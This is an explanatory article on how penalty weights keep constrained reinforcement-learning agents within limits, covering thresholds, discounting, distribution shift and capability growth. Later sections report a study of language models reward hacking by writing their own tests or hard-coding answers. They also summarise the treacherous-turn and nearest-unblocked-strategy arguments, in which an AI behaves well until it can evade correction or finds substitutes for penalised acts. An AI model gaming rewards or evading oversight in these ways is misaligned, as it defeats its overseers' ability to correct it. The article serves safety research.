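The opposite changes lower the threshold. If the city widens the safe route and its return rises to 11, the threshold falls to 1 and the margin grows to 4. Changes can also cancel out: a shortcut that returns 18 but costs 4 has the same ratio of 2 as the original. (Discounting can shrink the cost too, when the damage comes long after the error, and an agent with new abilities may find violations with a higher ratio.)

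### An upper bound from a cautious policy

Designers seldom know the threshold, but with a positive budget they can sometimes find an upper bound for it. To do so, they need a policy that stays strictly within the budget. Suppose this policy leaves an amount ξ of the budget unused and returns s less than the best compliant policy. For any violating policy that exceeds the budget by e and returns g more than the best compliant policy, the penalty weight must exceed g/e.

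Mix the two policies, following the violating one on a fraction ξ/(ξ + e) of runs and the cautious one on the rest. The overspending and the underspending then cancel exactly, so the mixture complies with the constraint, and a compliant policy can't return more than V(b). Compared with V(b), the mixture gains gξ/(ξ + e) and loses se/(ξ + e). The gain can't exceed the loss, so gξ ≤ se, and therefore

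g/e ≤ s/ξ.

This holds for every violating policy, so the threshold w* is at most s/ξ, the cautious policy's shortfall in return divided by its unused budget.

Every Lagrange multiplier λ obeys the same bound, λ ≤ s/ξ. The cautious policy's return, V(b) − s, is at most V(b − ξ), and the inequality that defines a multiplier, evaluated at u = b − ξ, gives V(b − ξ) ≤ V(b) − λξ. Together these give λξ ≤ s. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2022) prove this bound on the multiplier for constrained Markov decision processes in *Convergence and Sample Complexity of Natural Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods*. They call the assumption that a cautious policy exists mild in practice, because designers usually know of one.

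Suppose the designers relax the robot's budget to 0.5. The best compliant policy now takes the shortcut on half its trips and returns 11. The designers know of a long detour that avoids all flowers and returns 7. Its shortfall is 4 and it leaves 0.5 of the budget unused, so the threshold is at most 4/0.5 = 8. If new flower beds appear along the detour and raise its cost to 0.4, it leaves only 0.1 unused, and the bound rises to 4/0.1 = 40.

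The threshold is 2 in both cases, because the new beds changed neither the shortcut nor the safe route. The bound depends on which cautious policy the designers know. The safe route returns 10 at no cost, so its shortfall is 1, and dividing by 0.5 gives a bound of 2, which equals the threshold. A bound of 40 doesn't mean that a weight of 5 is too low, but a bound below 5 would guarantee that the weight is high enough.

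Such a guarantee doesn't require the exact value of V(b), since any overestimate gives a valid but looser bound. The robot can't earn more than 12 under any policy, so the safe route's shortfall is at most 2 and the threshold is at most 2/0.5 = 4. That is enough to approve a weight of 5. With a budget of 0.1, the same calculation gives a bound of 20, which is too loose to show whether a weight of 5 is enough.

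Research papers often use the largest possible overestimate, replacing the shortfall with the largest return any policy could earn. Wang, Miao and Zou (2022), in *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, assume rewards between 0 and 1 and bound the multiplier by 2/(ζ(1 − γ)), where ζ is the unused budget and γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.99 and ζ = 0.1, the bound is 2,000. *Learning Constrained Markov Decision Processes With Non-stationary Rewards and Constraints* (2024) penalizes only the excess over the budget, as in the penalty studied here, and proves that a weight of L/ρ is enough, where L is the number of steps in an episode and ρ is the margin by which a cautious policy stays within the budget. Such bounds are useful for limiting the search for a multiplier to a finite range, but a penalty weight of 2,000 would greatly magnify errors in the estimated cost.

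No policy can use less than a budget of zero, so the bound doesn't apply to any of the five rows in the table above, although the threshold is finite in each. Wolf, Fatkhullin and He (2026), in *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization*, point out that policies strictly under budget may not exist in practice, and assume only that some policy stays within budget. But they penalize the square of the excess, which guarantees that any violation is small, not that there is none.

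A constraint with no slack can also become impossible to satisfy after a small change. *Stability Analysis of an Integrated Multistage Stochastic Programming and Markov Decision Process* (2025) gives an example in which only one decision complies, and an arbitrarily small change in the data leaves none that do. Similarly, if every route gave the delivery robot a one-in-a-thousand chance of brushing a flower, no policy could meet a budget of zero, whatever the penalty weight.

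### Why a small change can cause a large violation

Suppose the shortcut's return rises from 12 while everything else stays the same. The threshold is the shortcut's return minus 10, so it reaches the weight of 5 when the shortcut returns 15. At a return of 14.99, the shortcut scores 9.99 after the penalty, and an optimal robot never takes it. At 15.01, it scores 10.01, and the robot takes it on every trip. This increase of 0.02 in one return raises the cost from 0 to 1, while the best attainable score rises only from 10 to 10.01.

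Such jumps are typical of problems with finitely many states and actions. If we plot every policy's cost against its return, the points fill a polygon whose corners are deterministic policies. On either side of the budget, the penalised score is a linear function of cost and return, so it is highest at a corner or where an edge of the polygon meets the budget. A small change in the environment moves these points only slightly, but it can change which of them scores highest, and the new best point may be far from the old one. *Robustness of policies in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Zadorojniy and Shwartz, 2005) notes that, in optimisation generally, the best solution need not vary continuously with a problem's parameters.

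They also show that an agent with a hard constraint can often adapt more gradually. With one constraint, some optimal policy randomises in at most one state, and a small change in the budget usually requires only a small change in that probability. If the budget falls from 0.5 to 0.49, the robot takes the shortcut on 49% of its trips instead of 50%. An agent whose penalty has become too weak doesn't make such a small adjustment. If the first extra trip along the shortcut raises its score, so does each further trip until the straight piece of V ends.

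The size of the jump therefore equals the length of that piece. In the two-route example, it is one unit of cost. If a robot instead had ten small shortcuts, each with a cost of 0.1 and each slightly less rewarding than the last, it would add them one at a time as the threshold rose, and its violations would grow in steps of 0.1.

In a smooth problem, the violation grows gradually once the threshold exceeds the weight. Suppose the robot can cut a corner by any amount u, which counts as a violation of size u and adds ku − u² to its return. The first bit of cutting is worth k per unit and each further bit is worth less, so the threshold is k. With a weight of 5, the best amount of cutting is zero as long as k is at most 5, and (k − 5)/2 after that. A threshold of 5.02 leads to a violation of 0.01, whereas the two-route robot's violation jumped to 1. The gradual growth gives an operator a chance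 to notice the problem while it is small, but the violation can still become larger than the two-route robot's. At a threshold of 8, it is 1.5.

Many training methods smooth the jump by adding an entropy bonus, which rewards the agent for choosing more randomly. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) add one in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* because several policies can be optimal at the same multiplier, as the two routes are at a weight of 2. In a test problem with two options, their method converged, while a standard method without the bonus kept oscillating.

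If the bonus has strength τ, the robot takes a shortcut that returns r with probability

1 / (1 + exp((15 − r)/τ)).

With τ = 1, the probability is 5% when the shortcut returns 12, 50% when it returns 15 and 95% when it returns 18. The probability now rises gradually instead of jumping, but the penalty no longer prevents every violation, and the robot tramples flowers on about one trip in twenty even with a margin of 3. With τ = 0.1, violations at the original return are negligible, and the probability rises from 5% to 95% between returns of 14.7 and 15.3. Lu and colleagues prove a general limit, proportional to 1/τ, on how fast the cost can respond to a change in the multiplier. A weaker bonus raises this limit, so the guarantee of a gradual response disappears as τ approaches zero.

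### How far the multiplier can move

If only the rewards change, a designer who knows roughly how much they have changed can use the definition of the threshold to limit how far it could have moved. In a finite problem with a zero budget, the threshold is the largest ratio of extra return to cost among the deterministic policies that violate the constraint. If no policy's return changes by more than η, the extra return changes by at most 2η, because the violating policy's return may rise while the best compliant policy's return falls, or the reverse. The threshold therefore moves by at most 2η/c, where c is the smallest positive cost of any deterministic policy. For the slower safe route, η is 6 and c is 1, so the bound is 12, and the actual change was 6.

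The bound is weak when small violations are possible. Suppose the robot can also clip the edge of a flower bed, for a return of 10.02 at a cost of 0.01. The ratio is 2, the same as for the shortcut. If the return from clipping rises to 10.08, the ratio and the threshold both rise to 8, even though the best return at any given budget changes by at most 0.06. The resulting violation is also tiny in this case, because the robot clips the edge but still avoids the shortcut.

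Shwartz and Altman (1991) studied how the optimal value and policy of a constrained Markov decision process respond to small changes in transition probabilities and immediate costs. *Learning in Markov Decision Processes under Constraints* (2020) uses multipliers to analyse how the best return varies with the budget. But a stable best return doesn't guarantee a stable threshold, because the threshold is a slope of V, and a function can change very little while its slope changes a great deal.

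*Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Tercan and Ozay, 2025) adapts a result from linear programming to bound how much the multipliers change when the agent's starting distribution changes. The combined change in the solution and its multipliers is at most a constant times the change in the starting distribution. The constant depends on which actions the original solution uses and which constraints have slack. The bound requires the dynamics, rewards and costs to stay the same, and the paper leaves changes in the dynamics to future work.

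The theorem, as stated, covers starting distributions at any distance from the original, but a simple example shows that it can't hold that broadly. Suppose the robot has a budget of 0.5 and starts from one of two depots. The shortcut takes one unit of cost from either depot, and gains 2 from depot A and 8 from depot B. If 40% of trips start at B, the best compliant policy takes the shortcut on all of them and uses the remaining 0.1 on trips from A. Any extra budget would also go to trips from A, so the multiplier is 2, and it is still 2 when 49% of trips start at B. At 51%, the budget no longer covers every trip from B, so extra budget is worth 8 per unit and the multiplier is 8. The multiplier changes by 6 however small the step across 50%, so no fixed constant times the size of the step can bound the change. The bound is reliable only while the same actions remain in use.

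With a weight of 5, the depot example also reverses the earlier pattern. The threshold jumps from 2 to 8, but the violation grows gradually. At 51%, the robot takes the shortcut on every trip from B and exceeds its budget by 0.01.

For changes in the dynamics, Wu, Zurek and colleagues (2026), in *Lyapunov-Based Sample Complexity Analysis for Weakly-Coupled MDPs*, prove an explicit bound. Their setting resembles a maintenance team that looks after many identical machines and can service only a fixed fraction of them at a time. On average over time, this reduces to a constrained problem for a single machine with two actions, service or leave alone, and the multiplier measures the value of extra service capacity. Let δ be the largest total change in the next-state probabilities for any state and action. If δ is small enough, the multiplier changes by at most

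δ · H · (1 + 6K),

where H is the gap in long-run value between the best and worst states, and K measures how strongly the system reacts to disturbances. With H = 10 and K = 3, for example, the multiplier moves by at most 190δ.

The assumptions are demanding. The agent maximises average reward over an infinite future without discounting. It must use its budget exactly, and the rewards and costs don't change. Under the optimal policy, the machine can get from any state to any other and doesn't cycle with a fixed period. The policy mixes the two actions in exactly one state, every action it never uses is strictly worse than the one it does use, and small disturbances die out. Requiring a mixing state excludes the zero-budget robot, whose best policy always takes the safe route.

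The limit on δ is even stricter. It is the smallest of five quantities, one of which depends only on the number of states and on how quickly the starting state stops affecting the system. For ten states and a mixing time of five steps, that quantity alone caps δ at about 0.0003. A shift of that size would move the multiplier in the example by less than 0.06. Wu and colleagues prove that below the limit, the optimal policy changes only in the one state where it mixes actions, so the theorem does not cover any shift large enough to bring a new action into use. The limit suits their purpose of bounding the effect of estimating probabilities from a large sample, but a robot that moves to another city will usually face a much larger change.

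Calculating H and K also requires solving the original problem. A designer who can do that and knows the new transition probabilities can solve the new problem just as easily and find the exact new threshold. The bound is therefore useful mainly when the designer knows only that the new probabilities are within δ of the old ones.

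## How delay before failure raises the required penalty

A penalty usually applies when damage occurs, but the mistake that caused the damage may have come much earlier. For example, a delivery robot rolling down a slope towards a flower bed may be going too fast to stop in time while it is still some way from the flowers. Most agents discount the future, so the penalty counts for less when the robot makes the mistake than when it reaches the flower bed. The delay therefore raises the penalty weight needed to prevent the violation, even if no reward has changed.

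In *Safe Value Functions*, Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) calculate how large a penalty is enough in such cases. The agent must never enter a failure state, and it receives the penalty once, when it enters one. The viability kernel is the set of states from which at least one policy avoids failure forever. From any other state, the agent is certain to fail whatever it does, although this may take a while. The robot on the slope is in one of these states. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022) call them irrecoverable. *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (2021) applies the same idea to patients whom no treatment can save.

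A state can look far from failure even when failure is already unavoidable. In *Viability of Future Actions*, Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025) trained agents to balance a pendulum with a motor, where tipping 90° from upright counts as failure. The reward is highest at a tilt of 40°, but the motor is too weak to hold the pendulum there, so a pendulum at rest at 40° is bound to fail even though it is still 50° from the limit. With a penalty of 90, the trained agents tilted the pendulum towards 40° but kept it at angles from which they could recover.

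### The formula and its terms

Massiani and colleagues assume that every doomed state leads to failure within T steps. They prove that a finite penalty then makes every optimal policy both safe and the best of the safe policies, from every starting state in the viability kernel. In discrete time, a penalty weight w is large enough if it exceeds

[ r_doomed · (1 + γ + … + γ^T) + (r_exit − r_stay)/γ − V_min ] / γ^T.

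The terms are:

- r_doomed, the highest reward per step in any doomed state;
- r_exit, the highest reward for a step that ends outside the viability kernel;
- r_stay, the lowest reward for a step that starts and ends inside it;
- V_min, the return of the best safe policy from the worst state in the kernel;
- γ, the discount factor, which multiplies a reward once for each step of delay;
- T, the longest possible time to failure.

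The formula comes from requiring the lower bound on the return from staying in the kernel to exceed the upper bound on the return from leaving, then solving for w. An agent that stays gets at least r_stay now and V_min from the next step on. An agent that leaves gets at most r_exit now and r_doomed on each later step, and incurs the penalty at most T steps after arriving in a doomed state, when its discounted size is wγ^T.

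A longer delay before failure raises the required penalty because the agent can collect more rewards on the way and because the penalty is discounted more heavily. Discounting also limits the total value of those rewards, but the increase needed to offset the discounting of the penalty grows without limit. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the worst safe return is 0 and the discount factor γ is 0.9, the sufficient penalty is 9.8 for a delay of 5 steps, 22.9 for 10 and 82.4 for 20.

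These figures are upper bounds on the exactness threshold because the formula compares the most rewarding way to fail with the worst safe state, and an agent may never face that choice.

### A robot on a shelf

In one of the paper's examples, the bound equals the threshold. A robot drives along a shelf of length L = 1 at speed v = 0.2. On the shelf, it loses 1 unit of reward per unit of time until it reaches the far end, where it can stay without further loss. If it drives over the ledge, it gains 1 unit of reward per unit of time as it falls, and breaks when it hits the ground. The reward is badly designed on purpose, so that only the penalty can keep the robot on the shelf. The discount time constant is 1, so a reward one time unit away counts for 37% of its value.

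A robot at the ledge needs 5 time units to reach the far end, which gives a discounted return of −0.99. The table compares this return with the return from driving off the ledge, for falls of three lengths.

| Length of fall | Gain from falling | Discounted cost | Threshold | Score for falling at a weight of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.63 | 0.368 | 4.4 | −3.05 |
| 2 | 1.86 | 0.135 | 13.7 | −0.49 |
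| 3 | 1.94 | 0.050 | 39.0 | 0.45 |

With a weight of 10, the robot stays on the shelf if the fall lasts 1 time unit, because −0.99 is better than −3.05. If the fall lasts 2 or 3, it drives off. The margin falls from 5.6 to −3.7 to −29, although the rewards per unit of time, the shelf and the penalty stay the same. Between the first row and the last, the gain rises by only a fifth, while the discounted penalty falls to about a seventh. So most of the increase in the threshold comes from heavier discounting of the penalty.

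Even without the odd reward for falling, the robot would have a reason to fall, because it would avoid the reward it loses by driving to the far end. The thresholds would then be 2.7, 7.3 and 20.0, so a weight of 10 would fail only for the longest fall.

The required penalty also depends on where the robot starts. A robot that starts in the middle of the shelf is closer to the far end and further from the ledge, and its thresholds are 1.7, 6.4 and 19.1. For a fall of 2 time units, a weight of 10 is therefore enough if the robot always starts in the middle, but not if it starts at the ledge. A designer who tested only from the middle would approve that weight, and it would be inadequate if the robot later started at the ledge.

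Making the robot more far-sighted lowers the required penalty only up to a point. For the shortest fall, the threshold is 27 with a time constant of 0.25 and 4.4 with a time constant of 1, but 5.0 with a time constant of 5. A more far-sighted robot gives more weight to the penalty, but also to the long unpleasant drive.

### Longer stopping times

Thomas and colleagues illustrate the same problem with a car and a pedestrian. A car that is too close and going too fast will hit the pedestrian even if it brakes at once. The longest delay between the point of no return and the collision is the time the car needs to stop.

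Many physical changes lengthen that time. According to *Driving in adverse weather conditions (226 to 237)* in Britain's Highway Code, stopping distances at least double on wet roads and can be ten times greater on ice. With steady braking from the same speed, twice the distance takes twice the time. Heavier vehicles often take longer to stop too. FMCSA, the US truck and bus regulator, warns that trucks and buses need much more time and distance to stop than smaller vehicles, and that a heavy load adds to the distance. If the braking force is fixed, doubling the mass doubles the stopping time. But an empty truck can need more room than a full one because its tyres grip less, according to the Georgia Department of Driver Services' *2.6 Controlling Speed*, so an engineer should measure the stopping time itself rather than infer it from weight alone.

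The penalty formula of Thomas and colleagues needs only the range of the rewards, the discount factor and the longest delay H:

penalty per step > (r_max − r_min)/γ^H − r_max.

The agent receives this penalty on every step after the failure, forever. Dividing it by 1 − γ converts it to a single penalty at the moment of failure. The formula then has the same structure as the one in *Safe Value Functions*: the most reward the agent could collect before failing, minus the least it could collect by staying safe, divided by the discount over the delay. This version is easier to use because it replaces the worst safe return, which designers seldom know, with r_min/(1 − γ).

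Suppose a car chooses an action ten times a second and takes 3 seconds to stop on a dry road, so that H is 30. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the guarantee requires a penalty above 0.35 per step, or 35 as a single charge. If the stopping time doubles in the rain, the single charge rises to 83. On ice, with ten times the dry-road stopping time, it is about 1,940. These penalties are sufficient but may not be necessary, so a single charge of 50 might still work in the rain, though it is guaranteed only on the dry road. Limiting the car's top speed on ice would shorten the longest delay and so lower the penalty needed for the guarantee.

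Thomas and colleagues built the formula into a training method that uses a learned model to predict short sequences of future states. On four simulated robots, the method matched or beat the returns of several safe-learning algorithms with far fewer safety violations. When the researchers set the penalty by hand, larger values reduced violations but slowed learning. They counted violations during training, when agents also fail by accident, so the results don't show how close the formula comes to the real threshold.

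The method also recalculates the penalty as it observes new rewards, which protects against one kind of shift. But it uses a fixed horizon, which was 10 steps in the experiments. If worn brakes raised the true delay to 30 steps, the calculated penalty would not change. A planner that looks only 10 steps ahead would have a worse problem, because its plan would not include a collision 30 steps away and no penalty could affect its choice.

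### Two reward designs for a satellite

The effect of delay depends on what the agent can gain by failing. Massiani and colleagues show this with a simplified satellite that fails if it comes too close to the planet or drifts out of radio range. Its thruster pushes it towards or away from the planet, and its task is to settle at a distance of 10. The discount factor is 0.6, so each step of delay removes 40% of the penalty's remaining effect.

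The simplest reward is 1 at the target with zero velocity and 0 everywhere else. A doomed satellite then earns nothing, so any penalty above zero is enough. Designers often avoid such rewards because an agent rarely reaches the target by chance and so learns slowly.

A more generous design gives a reward of 1 whenever the satellite is within 1 unit of the target distance, at any velocity. Some satellites collect this reward even though they are moving too fast to avoid failure, and the design needs a penalty of 111. Another design subtracts 1 for high speed and a further amount for thrust. Some safe states then have negative reward, so failing early can score better than a long recovery, and the required penalty is 136.

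The reward per step in both designs is at most about 2 in either direction, so a designer might think a penalty of 10 is more than enough. It is too small because the penalty's effect fades over the delay before failure. In a version with no reward, a penalty of 1 had shrunk to less than 0.01 in the doomed states it affected least. The figures of 111 and 136 are the penalties at which every safe option scores above every doomed one. Safety does not strictly require that much, so the exactness thresholds could be lower.

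The paper's advice on rewards follows from the formula. Positive rewards in safe states and negative rewards in doomed states never raise the required penalty, but positive rewards in doomed states and negative rewards in safe states can. With the simplest satellite reward, the agent gains nothing from failing that a delay could magnify, so a longer delay does not raise the required penalty.

### Charging earlier, or without discounting

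If the designers know where the point of no return is, they can apply the penalty there. If the shelf robot receives the penalty when it crosses the ledge instead of when it hits the ground, the penalty counts in full however long the fall lasts. The threshold then equals the gain in the table (1.63, 1.86 or 1.94), so a weight of 2 would be enough for a fall of any length. Massiani and colleagues therefore advise penalising the earlier of two doomed states when one leads to the other.

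The point of no return is difficult to locate. *Viability of Future Actions* shows that the penalty can apply anywhere on the way to failure, provided that it never applies to an action that keeps the agent in the viability kernel. On a dry road, a sensor could trigger the penalty when the car gets within 20 metres of a pedestrian at a certain speed. On ice, the car reaches the point of no return much further from the pedestrian, so the penalty again comes late. Designers who increase the trigger distance as a precaution will penalise some safe driving on dry roads.

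Removing the discount would also stop the penalty from fading. The shelf robot would then lose 5 by driving to the far end and gain T by falling for T time units, so its thresholds would be 6, 7 and 8, and a weight of 10 would cover all three. Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, derive a penalty for undiscounted problems in which chance plays a part and every run ends at a goal or in failure. Unless the lowest possible reward is already more severe, it is

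(r_max − r_min) · D / K,

where D is the longest expected time until a run ends. K measures controllability, the smallest difference that a change of policy makes to the chance of ending safely. The penalty grows in proportion to D instead of exponentially.

Weak control also raises the required penalty, as a long delay does. In one of their examples, an action has an unintended result with probability p, and the controllability is |1 − 2p|. At p = 0.45 the controllability is 0.1, which alone multiplies the required penalty by ten. Slippery ground could therefore raise the required penalty even for an agent that does not discount future rewards.

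### Conditions on the theorem

The theorem in *Safe Value Functions* covers deterministic systems. Massiani and colleagues expect it to extend to systems with random disturbances if some states remain safe whatever the disturbance. If no such states exist, they recommend a different definition of safety, such as a limit on the probability of failure.

When the limit on failures is above zero, there may be no fixed charge per failure that selects the best permitted policy. In one of their examples, that policy takes a risky action 10% of the time. The agent always takes the action if the penalty is below 10 and never takes it if the penalty is above 10. At exactly 10, every frequency scores the same. Penalizing only the excess over the limit avoids this problem, but that penalty depends on how often the policy fails across many runs, so designers can't implement it as a fixed charge at each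 failure.

Thomas and colleagues outline an extension to random systems, but it has a related problem. They call an action unacceptable if its lowest possible risk of eventual failure is at least p, and assume that such an action leads to failure within H steps with probability at least q. Their formula divides by qγ^H − p, which must be positive. But they also state that q can't exceed p, which makes the divisor negative, so no penalty meets the condition. The argument can still work if there is a gap between the risks of acceptable and unacceptable actions, for example if every acceptable action has a risk below 1% and every unacceptable one leads to failure within H steps at least half the time. Without a gap, two actions with almost equal risks can fall on opposite sides of the limit, and a small difference in reward can outweigh the difference in expected penalties.

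The theorem also requires an upper limit on the time to failure. Many standard models of motion have no such limit, because the time to failure grows indefinitely as the starting state approaches the edge of the viability kernel. The discounted cost then approaches zero, and the threshold can be infinite. Massiani and colleagues argue that such models are unrealistic near the edge. For example, a common model of walking includes states in which a fall is inevitable but takes infinitely many steps, whereas more detailed calculations suggest that a walker who can avoid falling can always stop within two steps. This argument is reasonable for legged robots, but engineers would have to check it for each new system.

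Finally, the proof assumes exact value functions, meaning the agent knows the best attainable score from every state. A neural network only estimates these scores, and an error in its estimates for doomed states can spread to its estimates for safe ones. Massiani and colleagues leave open whether any finite penalty guarantees safety for policies represented by neural networks.

*Viability of Future Actions* shows that for agents trained with an entropy bonus, any penalty above a finite threshold makes the most likely action in each state safe. Some violations remain at any finite penalty, as in the two-route example, but operators often deploy only the most likely action after training. This result still assumes an exact solution. In the paper's grid-world test, the smallest penalty that made the most likely actions safe depended on the strength of the bonus, so a designer who changes the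 bonus has to check the penalty again.

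## What happens when the agent becomes more capable

The threshold can also move when the environment, the rewards and the costs stay the same. A software update might let the delivery robot plan further ahead, or a better motor might let it climb steps. Either would enlarge its policy set, the set of policies it can find and carry out. The effect on the threshold depends on whether the compliant policies or the violating ones gain more.

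### The threshold as a function of the policy set

Write Π for the policy set, and V_Π(b) for the best return that any policy in Π attains within the budget. The exactness threshold for Π is

w*(Π) = the supremum, over all π in Π with C(π) > b, of (R(π) − V_Π(b)) / (C(π) − b),

or zero if no violation adds to the return. This is the earlier definition, applied to one policy at a time.

If the agent gains only violating policies, V_Π(b) stays the same, because it depends only on compliant policies. The supremum now covers all the old ratios and some new ones, so it can rise but can't fall.

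If the agent gains only compliant policies, and the best of them raises V_Π(b) by d, the ratio for each violating policy falls by d/(C(π) − b). The threshold therefore falls, or stays the same if d is zero or the threshold was already zero.

Randomising complicates the first argument. With a positive budget, a mixture of a new violating policy and a cautious old one may comply, so new violations can raise V_Π(b) as well. The conclusion still holds. When the agent can randomise, the threshold is the smallest multiplier, and the multipliers are the values of λ ≥ 0 that minimise

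D(λ) = the maximum, over all π in Π, of R(π) − λ(C(π) − b).

Each policy contributes a straight line in λ. The line slopes downwards if the policy violates the constraint, and is flat or slopes upwards if it complies. Adding a downward line can't move the smallest minimiser to the left, and adding a flat or upward line can't move it to the right.

In the two-route example, the budget is 0, the weight is 5 and the threshold is 2, so the margin is 3. Suppose the robot learns to climb steps, which opens a route through a botanical garden that returns 30 at a cost of 2. The threshold rises to (30 − 10)/2 = 10, and the margin falls to −5. The robot now takes the garden route, because it scores 20 after the penalty and the safe route still scores 10. But climbing steps might also improve the best safe route. If its return rises to 28, the threshold is (30 − 28)/2 = 1, the margin is 4, and the robot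 complies.

So growth in capability has no fixed effect on the threshold. At a weight of 5, the robot takes the safe route if its return is above 20, even if the garden route's return is higher. If the robot becomes twice as productive on every route, the threshold doubles, as it does when all rewards double. If a spring update adds the garden route and the better safe route only arrives in autumn, the robot will trample flowers until then.

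Some designs compare each action with a fixed default instead of with the best compliant policy. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) penalise an agent's actions according to how far they depart from a conservative default, such as doing nothing. They prove that the agent always chooses the default if the penalty weight is at least the largest ratio of utility gained to penalty incurred, over every candidate action in every state. A more capable agent that proposes more candidates can raise this minimum weight but not lower it, because new candidates don't improve the default.

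Overman and Bayati base their design on attainable utility preservation, a method by Alex Turner and others that penalises an action for changing how well the agent could pursue a set of other goals. They point out that the original method has no principled way to choose the weight for a given safety target. *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019) divides the penalty by a scale term.

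The scale term can depend on capability. A natural choice is the total value the agent could attain on the other goals after taking the default action. If a more capable agent could attain twice as much, an action with the same absolute effect incurs half the penalty, and the designer must double the weight to deter it. If the action's effect doubles too, the penalty stays the same.

### Violations that training never found

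Suppose the robot could always climb steps but never happened to try the garden. Its designers would estimate the threshold at 2 from their trial runs, although the threshold for everything the robot could do is 10. An algorithm that raises the weight whenever cost exceeds the budget would make the same mistake, because a route the robot never takes adds nothing to the measured cost. The penalty also makes the robot less likely to discover the route, because losing reward for the first trampled flower teaches it to turn back before it finds out where the path leads.

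More search therefore makes the robot more likely to try the garden. If it does so on average once in 10,000 trips, it has a 37% chance of never trying the garden in a training run of 10,000 trips, but it will almost certainly try it in a run of 100,000.

A late discovery can look like a distribution shift, since in both cases a compliant robot starts to trample flowers after deployment. Returning the robot to its old city and letting it re-optimise there would distinguish them. The robot would go back to the safe route if the new city's rewards were the cause, but would keep trampling flowers if it had discovered a better violation. More search during training in the old city could have revealed that violation, but not rewards that exist only in the new city.

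In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) recorded how such discoveries spread through training. They studied reward hacking, in which an agent earns reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. Across 325 runs, they trained language models with 0.6 or 4 billion parameters on programming problems. Code earned 0.5 for compiling and another 3 for passing either the real tests or a weaker check. In one version of the environment, a model could pass the weaker check by writing its own test function. In another, it could hard-code the answers to the examples in the prompt.

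The researchers defined the onset of hacking as the first training step when at least half of the sampled answers were hacks. A model that hacked more often before training sometimes took longer to reach onset, while one that rarely hacked at first could find the exploit and soon rely on it. Sampling more answers per problem could make onset earlier, probably because a rare exploit was more likely to appear. In the version with visible examples, blatant hard-coding was at first much rarer than faulty code that happened to pass them, but hard-coding eventually dominated.

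The reward didn't penalise hacking, so the runs don't measure a threshold, but one can be calculated from the reward formula. This calculation counts each hack as one unit of cost, with a budget of zero. If a model's honest code always compiles and passes the real tests with probability p, it earns 0.5 + 3p on average, while a successful hack earns 3.5. The threshold for that problem is the difference, 3(1 − p), which is 0.3 for a problem the model solves 90% of the time and 2.7 for one it solves 10% of the time. A penalty of 1 would deter hacking only on problems the model solves more than two-thirds of the time, and only if the detector caught every hack.

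This also fits the finding that training on easy problems first, a common practice, led to earlier onset of hacking than many other orders did. Deng and colleagues suggest that this order concentrates the hard problems late in training, when few correct answers compete with the hacks.

### Context disasters and unblocked strategies

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky described the general worry years earlier in *Context disaster*, an entry on the explanatory website Arbital. The entry uses the term for an AI that does good while it is weak and harm once it is more capable. In one form, called "more options, more problems", the AI's goal stays the same but it has more options to choose from. Let U be the quantity that the AI maximises, and let V measure what people actually value, with V set to zero for never running the AI. The policy that maximises U has a positive V when the AI chooses from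 a narrow set of policies Π₁, but a negative V when it chooses from a wider set Π₂.

For example, an AI that maximises smiles can at first produce them only by being useful. With more options, it might give people heroin or stretch their faces with steel fingers. A penalised agent has the same kind of problem if its weight is above the old threshold but below the new one, w*(Π₁) < w < w*(Π₂). This happens to the robot with a weight of 5 when its threshold rises from 2 to 10.

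The argument assumes that the AI behaves as though it maximised a consistent utility function, that this function differs from human values in ways the narrow set never revealed, and that greater intelligence would not by itself correct the difference. These assumptions make a bad outcome possible, but they don't show that the harmful options will improve faster than the good ones. Yudkowsky gives a further reason to expect that they will, which he calls Goodhart's Curse. If U is an imperfect estimate of V, choosing the option with the highest U tends to select options that U overrates, and the effect grows with the number of options. With a penalty, a wider search therefore tends to favour violations whose harm the designers have underestimated. This is a good reason where harm is hard to measure, but a weaker one where it is easy to count.

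The entry also discusses a "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well because it expects its designers to correct it if it doesn't, and then misbehaves once they can't. To do this, the AI must model people well, recognise that its goals differ from theirs and care about the long term. The delivery robot does none of these things, but it can still cross its threshold without deceiving anyone.

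The philosopher John Danaher objects that rigorous testing in a constrained environment should show whether an AI is safe before its release. Yudkowsky replies that tests on a weak AI give no statistical guarantee about a strong one, just as drawing balls from one barrel gives none about another. Danaher also complains that if we take treacherous turns seriously, no empirical evidence could rule one out. Yudkowsky accepts this for evidence about short-term outward behaviour, since a con man would hand over five-dollar bills to win someone's trust. But he says that records of the AI's thought processes might reveal its first intention to deceive.

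Designers can sometimes calculate a sufficient penalty weight, which is better than relying on tests. Suppose they know that no route can return more than 30 and that every violation has a cost of at least 1. The safe route returns 10, so the threshold can't exceed (30 − 10)/1 = 20, and a weight above 20 would be enough however capable the robot became. The barrel argument doesn't apply to this guarantee, because it comes from knowledge of the environment instead of a record of good behaviour. But the guarantee depends on the minimum cost staying the same. If a more skilful robot can commit violations with a cost of only 0.1, the bound rises to 200.

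The main example in Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* is about penalties. Programmers build an AI to make people happy and find it planning to give them heroin. They subtract 100 units of utility for that, and the AI plans to give them cocaine instead. As they penalise more drugs, the AI starts to design a new one, then to pay people to administer heroin, then to plan an advertising campaign for it. Each time its abilities grow, it finds a plan that is close to the last one but not on the list of penalised acts.

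The entry lists three preconditions: the AI must search for whatever achieves its goal, there must be too many possible actions for anyone to list every close substitute, and the designers must lack a complete definition of what they value. Noughts and crosses fails the second condition, because a programmer who forbids the centre square can check that no other square is equivalent to it.

In this story the cost function fails, even though 100 units are always enough to deter the listed act. Suppose the robot's cost counts only flower beds, and the robot finds a way across a newly seeded lawn that returns 12 at a measured cost of 0. By the formula, the best compliant return rises from 10 to 12, the threshold falls from 2 to 0 and the margin grows from 3 to 5. The robot now damages the lawn on every trip, and a higher weight would not deter it because the measured cost is 0. A large margin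 protects only against violations that the cost function counts.

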